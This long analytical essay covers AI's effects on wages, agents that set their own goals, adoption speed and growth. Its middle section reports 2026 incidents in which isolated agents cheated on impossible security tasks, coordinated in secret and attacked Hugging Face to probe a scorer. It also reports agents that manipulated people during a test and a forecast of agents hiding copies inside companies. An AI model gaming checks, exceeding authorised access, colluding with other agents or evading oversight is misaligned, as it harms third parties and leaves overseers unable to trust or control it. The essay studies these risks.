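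A small preference for human-made goods could still support high wages in a much richer economy. Suppose output is 100 today and workers receive half of it. If output rose to 5,000 and customers spent just 2 per cent of it on human work, workers would receive 100, twice as much as now. If they spent half a per cent, workers would receive 25, half as much as now. A preference this small would do little to slow growth, but the difference between half a per cent and 2 per cent could determine whether workers earn more or less than they do today, and nobody knows which figure is closer. The money might also go mostly to a few stars, as it does in sport and music.

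Another reply is that jobs are harder to automate than tasks. In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, which Chicago Booth Review quotes, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that someone has to perform together. Besides reading scans, for example, radiologists check each one against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is and sign the report. This is a reason to expect AI to take longer to replace whole jobs than its test scores suggest. The argument doesn't apply to AI that can do the whole bundle. People would still have to decide what they wanted such a system to do, but customers and owners can often decide that without employing anyone.

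Jobs that depend on trust and accountability could last longer, because people may want someone they can question, sue or vote out of office. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to reserve for people, such as that of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing even if machines could do everything. But holding someone responsible doesn't require many workers. One doctor could answer for the decisions of a thousand machines, just as one executive now answers for a large company. To preserve employment on today's scale, a law would have to require a person for each small group of patients or pupils, and taxpayers or customers would have to keep paying for work that machines could do more cheaply.

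## A technology that sets its own goals

Laws that reserve jobs for people, and taxes that share out the income machines generate, help only if people stay in charge of the machines. People always have so far, and forecasters have relied on that. To predict how cars would affect a country, a forecaster could ask what people would choose to do with them. Nobody intended smog or traffic jams, but both followed from ordinary decisions about where to live and how to get to work. If a machine pursued aims of its own, forecasters could no longer predict its effects just by knowing what people wanted from it.

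A machine doesn't need feelings or consciousness to have a goal. Here, a system has a goal if it keeps adjusting what it does to bring about the same outcome when circumstances change. A hammer has no goal until someone picks it up, whereas an agent does have one, although someone else may have chosen it.

### Four degrees of goal-setting

People use the phrase "sets its own goals" for several different abilities.

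| Degree | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a given goal | Reaches a specified outcome by methods that someone has laid down | A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees |
| Choosing intermediate goals | Works out what it has to achieve first | An AI agent, told to repair a program, decides to write a test that reproduces the fault |
| Pursuing an unintended goal | Aims at something other than what its makers meant | A program trained to win a boat race collects points instead |
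| Choosing final goals | Decides what to aim at in the end, as well as how to get there | A person gives up a career to become a monk; no clear case among machines |

An autopilot does far more than a thermostat, but it still only carries out a given goal, because pilots enter the route and engineers set how it responds. A trading algorithm has a little more freedom. When someone tells it to sell a block of shares, it decides when to sell and in what amounts, but it can only trade. A current AI agent can do almost anything a person can do with a computer, so it can choose intermediate goals that nobody listed beforehand. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* describes recent incidents in which agents made plans, changed them when they ran into trouble, and involved real people without being asked.

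Machines can do great harm even when they pursue the goal they were given. On 6 May 2010, an American fund's algorithm sold about $4 billion of futures contracts in twenty minutes and helped to set off a stock market crash. It was following its instructions to keep pace with trading volume and ignore the price. A different kind of failure occurred in 2016, when OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game and it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the course. The program could hardly plan, so the mistake was harmless. A system that combined an unintended goal with the ability to choose its own steps would be much more worrying.

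A system that sets its own goals would not have to choose its final goals. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent usually has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it later pursues others. The more likely problem is that training produces a goal that neither the developers nor the system chose.

### The argument that agents break the pattern

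The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI is an agent rather than a tool. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that "Atom bombs could not make decisions"; a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. At Davos in January 2026, he compared AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to The News' *When AI decides* (2026).

The claim that AI is the first tool to make decisions is too strong if taken literally, since a landmine also "decides" when to explode. But the person who lays a mine knows what will set it off, whereas nobody wrote down the rules an AI agent acts on, and its developers can only partly predict what it will do. In Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, Harari adds that AI can learn and change by itself, which makes it even harder to predict. An agent therefore differs from a tool in degree, depending on how well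 people can predict what the system will do.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives a fuller argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo calls it the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. It claims that without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
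2. These AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human ones.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo supports the second premise by arguing that many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and that goals learned on small tasks will sometimes grow in scope. Something similar happened to people, who evolved in small groups but sometimes try to change the whole world. AI might not follow the same course, since a system could become very good at answering questions without learning to pursue any outcome beyond a good answer.

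The third premise rests on the claims that human wishes are complicated and that methods for shaping an AI's goals are still poor. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call the track record of these methods uninspiring. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help. According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so an AI could understand human values perfectly and not act on them. But the thesis concerns only what is possible, so it does not imply that unintended goals are likely or that developers can't instil good ones.

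Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*, that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, links the third premise to the fourth. Bostrom lists five such goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An agent that calculates digits of pi has no reason to dislike people, but it could calculate more digits with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. Even a modest goal might not be safe. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could spend unlimited resources checking that it had made them, as long as it had nothing better to do and its goal included no penalty for checking.

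The last condition matters because further checks would soon stop being worthwhile if they had even a small downside. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's must explain what it means to "promote" a goal. If anything that raises the chance of success counts, then more computers promote nearly every goal, but often so slightly that a small downside or risk would outweigh the benefit. Bostrom also accepts that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack an easy way to do so or that face equally powerful rivals. The thesis therefore predicts a grab for resources most clearly in agents that are already very powerful, and much less clearly in the agents that companies use today.

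An AI might also face the control problem. The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that even an AI with a single-minded goal might refrain from creating a more powerful AI, because it could not be sure of controlling the new one. This would hold back an AI that had to build a successor to gain power, but not one that could gain power by acquiring money or computers.

Ngo is most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, the third and the second, judging each on the assumption that those earlier in the argument hold. He gives no probabilities, but if they were 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent in that order, the chance that all four premises held would be about 30 per cent. Someone could therefore think each premise more likely than not and still think the conclusion unlikely, although a 30 per cent chance of losing control of the future would be alarming.

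Only a permanent loss of human control requires all four premises. The historical pattern could break long before that. An agent that pursued an unintended goal for a week inside one company's computers would have effects that nobody had chosen.

### Corporations, armies and sheepdogs

Organisations and animals may be a better reference class for such agents than machines, because people have long lived with both and only partly set their goals. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. Two centuries later it ruled much of India, with an army at times larger than Britain's. The company had first used armed force to protect its trade, but force became a business in itself. The British government took over the company's territories only in 1858, after a bloody rebellion.

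States and armies can also depart from their founders' aims. Twelve years after the French Republic was founded in 1792, one of its own generals became emperor. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts by soldiers or other officials to seize power between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Very few of the attempts took place in rich democracies, so control over an army seems to depend heavily on the institutions around it.

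Domesticated animals are the closest parallel to how AI systems acquire goals. A breeder selects dogs that behave well without specifying their goals, much as a developer rewards a model for good behaviour during training. Sheepdogs herd because breeders kept parts of the wolf's hunting behaviour and suppressed the killing, though some dogs still attack sheep.

On this record, partial failures of control are common, and people usually recover from them, sometimes after terrible harm. That makes these cases a better guide to AI agents than steam engines. But corporations and armies consist of people, who get tired, disobey orders and care what happens to their families. A general who plans a coup has to win over other officers, any of whom might inform the government. Copies of one AI system might need much less persuading. Animals can act without people's cooperation, but they can't outplan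 their owners.

None of these precedents has both non-human members and the ability to plan better than a person, so their record probably understates the risk from very capable AI. The record may be a better guide to today's agents, because they still do poorly at some open-ended work, as the Princeton-led shadow evaluations showed.

Some writers called technology autonomous long before advanced AI. In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean all methods people adopt for their efficiency, in offices and governments as well as factories. Ellul thought people take up the most efficient method almost automatically, and that morals and politics then adapt to it. The American political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), described how people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. For example, a city that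 has built motorways may start to judge its success by how fast the traffic moves.

The pressure that Ellul and Winner described worked through human decisions, not through any aims of the machines themselves, so a forecaster could still predict a technology's effects by asking what people would find efficient. Their work does show that the historical pattern of people setting technology's goals was always fairly loose, because nobody decided what all the machines together would do to society, even though people decided what each one was for.

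### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on security tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one particular weakness, and under the instructions any other route counted as a failure. The designers had unintentionally made perhaps a third of the tasks impossible. Many agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, reconstructs how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

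Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found another way to get the answers, but they mistakenly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each one. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

Nobody had given the agents the intermediate goal of breaking into another company. They also seem to have pursued a mundane final goal that OpenAI did not intend, which was to get a passing score. OpenAI wanted to find out whether they could exploit a particular weakness. Trying too hard to follow instructions does not explain what they did, because the instructions ruled out other routes. An agent that shared OpenAI's aim would have reported that the task was impossible. Training that rewards passing scores could produce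 this behaviour, as rewarding points did in the boat race.

Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 471* that cooperation allowed the agents to "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping". The best evidence is that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that could help only the others. However, a researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have treated one another's requests as instructions. Bostrom's account of survival suggests another explanation. A software agent that can exist in many copies has little reason to preserve any one of them, as long as some copy keeps pursuing its goal. It could therefore sacrifice its own run without having acquired a new final goal.

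The conclusions about motive are less certain than the figures, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. These AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, which could have made the attackers look better coordinated or less deceptive than they were.

Anthropic's models have also gone beyond what anyone authorised. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), covers three incidents in which models from OpenAI or Anthropic broke through their boundaries and acted against real systems. In one, a Claude agent manipulated people during a security test that the UK government's AI Security Institute had permitted. IST stresses that nobody had specifically authorised these actions, and places all three incidents at Level 2 of its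 scale for loss of control. An agent can break through such boundaries while still pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

In these incidents, agents chose intermediate goals that their developers would have forbidden, and in the OpenAI case they probably also pursued an unintended goal. None of the incidents shows an AI system choosing its final goals.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) suggests a different reference class. The sociologist Charles Perrow used "normal accident" for disasters such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where small faults in a complicated system combine in a way nobody foresaw. The July attack partly fits, since it took both impossible tasks and a flaw in the barriers between agents. But the agents were looking for ways around the safety system, which the parts of a nuclear plant do not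 do. If each of 1,200 agents had only a 1 in 500 chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one would find it is about 91 per cent, and that agent could then tell the rest. Accident statistics from systems whose parts do not search for flaws will therefore understate the risk from agents.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra gives a more alarming assessment, that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating agents were known for six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Agents might next keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. In August, Cotra expected them to be able to do this within six months. There is no agreed way to measure such distances. The July agents also made little effort to hide from people, because they were trying to fool an automated scorer. Still, Cotra's comparison shows how much had changed since single agents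 edited the tests they had to pass.

### Tool, adviser or institution

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor view AI as a tool that people can control, and they offer this view as a description, a prediction and a recommendation. They argue that keeping control requires no technical breakthroughs, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They also think that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence, and that people gain power by using tools.

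The 2026 incidents count against the description more than against the recommendation. An agent that attacks a company without being told to is not behaving like an ordinary tool, but people can control things that are not tools. Banks, for example, limit what each cashier can do and keep records, rather than rely on every cashier being honest. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, include similar measures for AI, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and failed. Better barriers might have prevented the attack, but the attack also showed how thoroughly agents can test a barrier.

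The AI Futures Project disputes that such controls would be enough if the AI didn't share human goals. It also rejects the argument that intelligence is too vague a concept for a machine to have far more of it than people. It replies that although one can't say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, he was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew. This is a fair answer to the objection, but it doesn't show how soon such a machine will exist. Controls that work on agents about as capable as their supervisors might well fail against much more capable ones.

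*AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of reference class, arguing that they move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. Even if firms adopt AI slowly, the agents they adopt could still be hard to control.

Other critics reject talk of goals altogether. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that phrases such as "rogue agency" attribute a mind to statistical software and mislead regulators. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* denies that AI systems will spontaneously "grow their own goals". Both are useful warnings against the idea that software will suddenly become conscious and resent people. But the agents in July kept changing their methods to reach the same outcome, and security engineers have to plan for that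 whether or not anyone calls the outcome a goal. Training and impossible tasks are enough to explain this behavior, so it did not arise spontaneously either.

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi offer a more developed alternative. They call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare the models to libraries and languages, and to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise relations between people. On their account, someone who asks a language model a question is dealing indirectly with the many people who wrote the text it learned from, much as a shopper deals indirectly with distant farmers.

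This account explains well where a model's abilities come from and why its effects depend on the society that uses it, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect no agents. A developer can give a model tools and let it act repeatedly on the results, and the combination may pursue an outcome even if the model alone is more like a library. The comparison with bureaucracies isn't entirely reassuring, because officials can defend their department's budget long after anyone needs its services. But Farrell and Shalizi are right to focus on institutions. Western University's *We the Doomers* adds that computer scientists tend to focus more on how agents achieve their goals than on who sets them. OpenAI chose the July tests, the rewards used in training and the barriers, so human decisions still explain much of what happened.

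Whether AI systems become agents is partly a human decision. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) finds that the field has long been ambiguous about whether its purpose is to make tools for human goals or to create autonomous beings with their own goals. In *Two Models for Agentic AI* (2025), the economist Daron Acemoglu treats the choice as open. He contrasts AI advisers, which help people decide, with autonomous agents, which could displace workers and weaken people's control over their own lives. The contrast depends on separating intelligence from the pursuit of goals. An adviser could be extremely intelligent and still leave every decision to a person, in which case the historical pattern of people setting technology's goals would continue.

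Advisers are slower, however, and AI companies want agents that can work for long periods without supervision. If an agent took ten seconds over each step and a person needed ten minutes to approve it, the work would take 61 times as long as it would without approval. If a person had to approve only the riskiest 1 per cent of steps, it would take 1.6 times as long, which many firms could accept. But someone would have to identify those steps in advance, and an agent that chooses its own intermediate goals can take steps that nobody thought to list.

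## How fast AI spreads compared with earlier technologies

Firms gain from unsupervised agents only if they adopt them, and major technologies have usually taken decades to spread through firms, professions and households after their invention, a process called *diffusion*. American factories didn't get half their power from electricity until almost forty years after Edison's first generating stations. AI would break this pattern if it spread much faster, but researchers disagree even about how fast it is spreading now.

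### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", a category in which they also put major technologies like electricity and the internet. They mean that AI's largest effects will take decades, because a new method has to pass through several more stages before it changes how people work. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the main limits on its speed.

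| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd into popular ideas |
| Innovation, which turns methods into products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much the product helps | Capable models are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
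| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Adoption can also stall for reasons unrelated to the technology. Air traffic control still depends on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

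Faster research at AI companies would directly speed up only the first stage. The essay therefore says, in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, that its argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. On this view, neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing new model would be evidence for or against the thesis.

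In a footnote, however, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The concession is justified because better technology can shorten the later stages too, as one of their own examples shows. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Hundreds of millions of people had access, so the low usage supports the guide's point that deployment is not diffusion. But when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, use of thinking models rose dramatically. Users didn't have to learn a new skill, because much of the barrier was an awkward product, and OpenAI removed that barrier with a single release.

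### The "abnormal technology" reply

According to the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on the most cautious users. Their essay draws on a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most of these still rely on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital that wants a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, has to hold meetings, pay the developer, connect the program to its records and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion on a treatment plan can just type in the plan. AI is general enough, and similar enough to a human assistant, that people can start using it at work without a formal project.

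The two sides cite very different figures for doctors' use of AI. The AI Futures Project mentions a study in which 76 per cent used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two figures can hardly measure the same behaviour, and they probably differ because of who answered and what counted as a clinical decision.

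The AI Futures Project also argues that the most eager users set the pace, and that only three groups have to adopt AI for it to have enormous effects: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies could use it to build far more capable systems. Officials could use it to write policy, and the more capable systems might later help persuade governments to remove rules that slow AI down. The project accepts that factories face more barriers to adoption, especially where they need robots.

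The claim that eager users set the pace of AI adoption is strongest for AI research and weakest for services that thousands of separate organisations have to deliver. If one AI company speeds up its research, its rivals have to follow or fall behind, and everyone can use the resulting model. But a patient in a cautious hospital gains little when a hospital in another city adopts AI early.

Slow adoption might also hold back invention. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the two views, discusses whether developers could build human-level AI in an "ivory tower", without widespread use. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so driving doesn't inherently require decades of data. If future systems learn from as few examples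 as people do, they will depend much less on widespread use.

The two views lead to different expectations:

| What to observe | If AI is a normal technology | If AI is an abnormal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work time in which people use AI | Rises over decades | Rises quickly |
| Adoption after a large jump in ability | Continues at about the same pace | Speeds up |
| Work where errors are costly | AI makes few important decisions until long testing is over | Professionals consult AI before their institutions approve |
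| First very large effects | Across the economy, after organisations adapt | In AI companies, governments and armed forces |

The first row is a weaker test than it looks, because the AI Futures Project could accept slow adoption by hospitals and shops as long as AI companies automated their own research, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept very fast progress inside those companies. The most informative observation would be whether large gains in AI's ability lead other organisations to adopt it faster.

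### The 2024 comparison with personal computers

Much of this debate goes back to an August 2024 survey, which found that nearly 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code (Harvard Gazette, 2024). Only 20 per cent had used personal computers three years after the first mass-market model, or the internet two years after it became widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that people used AI for just 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of their working hours. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives higher figures for 2024, 45 per cent of adults and 1 to 7 per cent of working hours, so later results should be compared with the published figures.

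Price explains part of the difference between AI and computers. In the 1980s a household had to buy an expensive machine, while anyone with a phone can now try a chatbot for free. AI also spreads through the computers and internet connections that people spent decades acquiring. Price matters less at work, where the employer usually pays, and there the gap nearly disappears. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that 25 per cent of workers used a computer for their job in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, and that 27 per cent used generative AI for theirs two years after the launch of ChatGPT. AI therefore reached a similar share of workers about a year sooner, a much smaller lead than it had among all adults.

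Comparing numbers of users is also misleading because it ignores how much each person uses the technology. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month and someone who works with it all day both count as users. On the days when workers used AI in 2024, about a fifth used it for less than 15 minutes and a third for an hour or more. The government's 1984 survey asked only whether people used a computer, so it can't be used to compare hours of use.

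User counts can also mislead if they cover only the initial surge in sign-ups. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that it apparently had only 200 million a year later. People can sign up out of curiosity within two months, but an office needs far longer to reorganise its work.

### Adoption in 2026

Survey estimates of AI adoption in the United States now range from 6 to 62 per cent, depending on what they count. The same economists still survey adults every quarter. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports how many people use AI, and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports how much of their working time involves it. A Gallup poll of employees, described in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), measures daily use.

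The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* compiles the national results, and Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, breaks them down by firm size. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, counts how many of the firms in its records pay for AI. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, stresses that this sample does not represent all American firms.

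| What the figure counts | Share | Period in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose | 62% | May | Equitable Growth |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% | May | Equitable Growth |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% | Second quarter | FRED Blog |
| Employees who use AI at work daily | 13% | February | Tech Newsday |
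| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% | Second quarter | FRED Blog |
| Firms that used AI for any business function in the past two weeks | 25% | Late October | Kent Applied |
| The same, for firms with at least 250 employees | 41% | Average to early October | Willison |
| Firms in Ramp's records that paid for AI | 56% | September | Benaich |

The figures for firms differ partly because most firms are tiny. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of firms but employ 56 per cent of workers (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026). Census Bureau researchers put adoption last winter at 18 per cent, or 32 per cent when they weighted firms by number of employees (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). Even a firm that has adopted AI may use very little of it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues found that 69 per cent of the firms they surveyed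 in four countries used AI, but that their senior executives used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026).

The wording of a survey question can affect the result as much as the sample does. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that about 10 per cent said yes, up from 3.7 per cent in September 2023. The bureau then asked about use in "any business function", and the figure rose to about 18 per cent, although little had changed in the firms. In October 2026 an executive order made the bureau replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the answers barely changed.

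### Is adoption speeding up?

About 45 per cent of adults used AI in August 2024. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported 54.6 per cent a year later, and the share reached 62 per cent nine months after that. It grew by about ten percentage points a year in both periods, even though the models improved greatly. That fits the normal-technology view, although growth in the share of adults who use AI at all has to slow as it approaches 100 per cent.

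By contrast, AI adoption among firms appears to have sped up, according to Census Bureau figures. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 19.5 per cent in early May 2026, then about two and a half times as fast to 24.6 per cent by early October. Single surveys can be off by a point or so, and five months is a short time, but if the acceleration continued, it would be evidence against a fixed human pace of adoption.

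The share of working hours in which people use AI is the hardest measure to interpret. It rose from 4.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach half of all hours in about 35 years, a pace much like that of electrification. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach half in a little over eight years, far faster than electrification. Two years of data is too little to determine which path it will follow.

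Most of the increase came from new users. Dividing hours of AI use by the number of people who used AI in the past week suggests that a typical user spent about 15 per cent of working time with it in 2024 and 16 per cent in 2026. Equitable Growth calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. The survey team showed each person the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI helped with.

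Shallow use could deepen as people gain experience. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that people who had used AI for longer used it for more tasks, as one would expect if the first use is hard to learn and later ones are easier. In the talk *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the technology scholar Vinsel (2026) describes the same process in every earlier case: a few enthusiasts show what is possible, and most people wait until the benefit is obvious. Vinsel calls AI's adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even".

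However, surveys of working hours may become less useful as agents improve, because they measure the time people spend using AI. If someone spends five minutes giving an agent a task and it works through the night, only the five minutes count. A firm could hand over a lot of work this way while its staff spent the same number of hours using AI, or fewer.

### Driverless cars and prescriptions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors can do serious harm, and driverless cars are one of their main examples. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced data for improving the software again. A program learning chess can repeat this kind of loop millions of times in a few hours by playing against itself. Car developers needed more than two decades because they couldn't safely put thousands of cars with poor software on the road to learn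 faster.

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, now gives more than half a million paid rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That is only about one ride a week for every 700 Americans. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

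On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

A low average crash rate doesn't show that a car can handle a rare situation. Each mistake also matters more than a human driver's, because a fault in one Waymo car may be present in all of them. If one person drives into a construction site, the police can deal with that person, but if a Waymo car does, regulators have reason to restrict the whole fleet. Copied workers can spread quickly, but a shared fault can also get them stopped quickly. Recovery could be faster too, because a single update can correct every car.

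Doctors and other prescribers have also been cautious. Equitable Growth found that they use AI for prescribing less than its abilities would suggest, probably because of privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes a trial that began on 5 October, in which AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Another company's AI could already renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs in the state.

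Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Doctors supervise it less closely in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Because the stages depend on patient numbers rather than dates, they could pass quickly. A service with 50 new patients a day would complete the first two in ten days.

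Such a short trial makes sense for acne creams but not for more dangerous drugs. If none of the 500 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as one in 170. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 patients without a single case. The number of patients needed is a limit outside the AI system. Better AI might cause less harm, but showing this would take just as many patients unless regulators accepted other evidence, such as simulations.

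Utah also offers some support for the AI Futures Project's view, since one willing state can let a company start without waiting for the other 49. But Utah's permission doesn't let the company treat patients elsewhere, so most of the country may still have to wait, even if eager adopters provide evidence and put pressure on others.

### Fast progress, slow institutions

By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, had moved closer to their critics on the speed of AI research. In their 2025 guide they said AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on their research agenda. They still say that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI progress will.

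Kapoor and colleagues place this position between the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the view that existing professions and rules are fixed and technology should fit around them. They value institutions as a source of stability but think many need serious reform. They cite resistance to driverless cars, despite the cars' better safety record, as a case where protecting the status quo impedes progress.

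The delay before AI has transformative effects is partly a matter of choice, because how long institutions take to change depends on how hard governments and firms try to change them. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that these effects would take decades. If governments and firms adopted the reforms that Kapoor and colleagues want, AI could spread much faster than electricity did, though its speed would still depend on people and organisations.

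## Growth, productivity and employment since 2022

AI breaks the historical pattern only if it changes how much an economy produces or who does the work, however quickly people adopt it. American statistics now cover four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They provide little evidence yet on whether AI breaks the pattern, because people who expect its effects to come slowly and people who expect a break predict similar figures for most of this period.

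### What each view predicts for the 2020s

One view is that AI will raise productivity slowly because companies spend heavily on equipment for years before they learn to use it well, as American factories did with electricity. According to Conversable Economist's summary of Jones, AI's effect on growth will probably be modest for a decade or two. Better medicine might matter more to people than faster growth, but extra years of healthy life would barely show up in output figures.

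The other view is that the change will come late and fast. In the open letter of July 2026, quoted by ABC News, economists warned of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in a much shorter time, but they were referring to AI systems of the next ten years. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise before they collapse. Amodei's forecast is easier to test. According to Chicago Booth Review, he has said AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years.

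Suppose someone in 2022 thought the two views equally likely, and gave ordinary economic figures in 2026 a 90 per cent chance if the slow view was right and a 70 per cent chance if the other was. Seeing such figures should raise their confidence in the slow view only from 50 to 56 per cent.

The views diverge more by 2030. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth that year is below 2.5 per cent if the historical pattern continues, but above 6 per cent if machines everywhere improve as computers did. A rise to 6 per cent would be obvious within a year or two. A lasting rise from 2 to 3 per cent would take about sixteen years of data to distinguish from chance, if growth in any one year typically differs from its average by about two percentage points.

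### Building data centres

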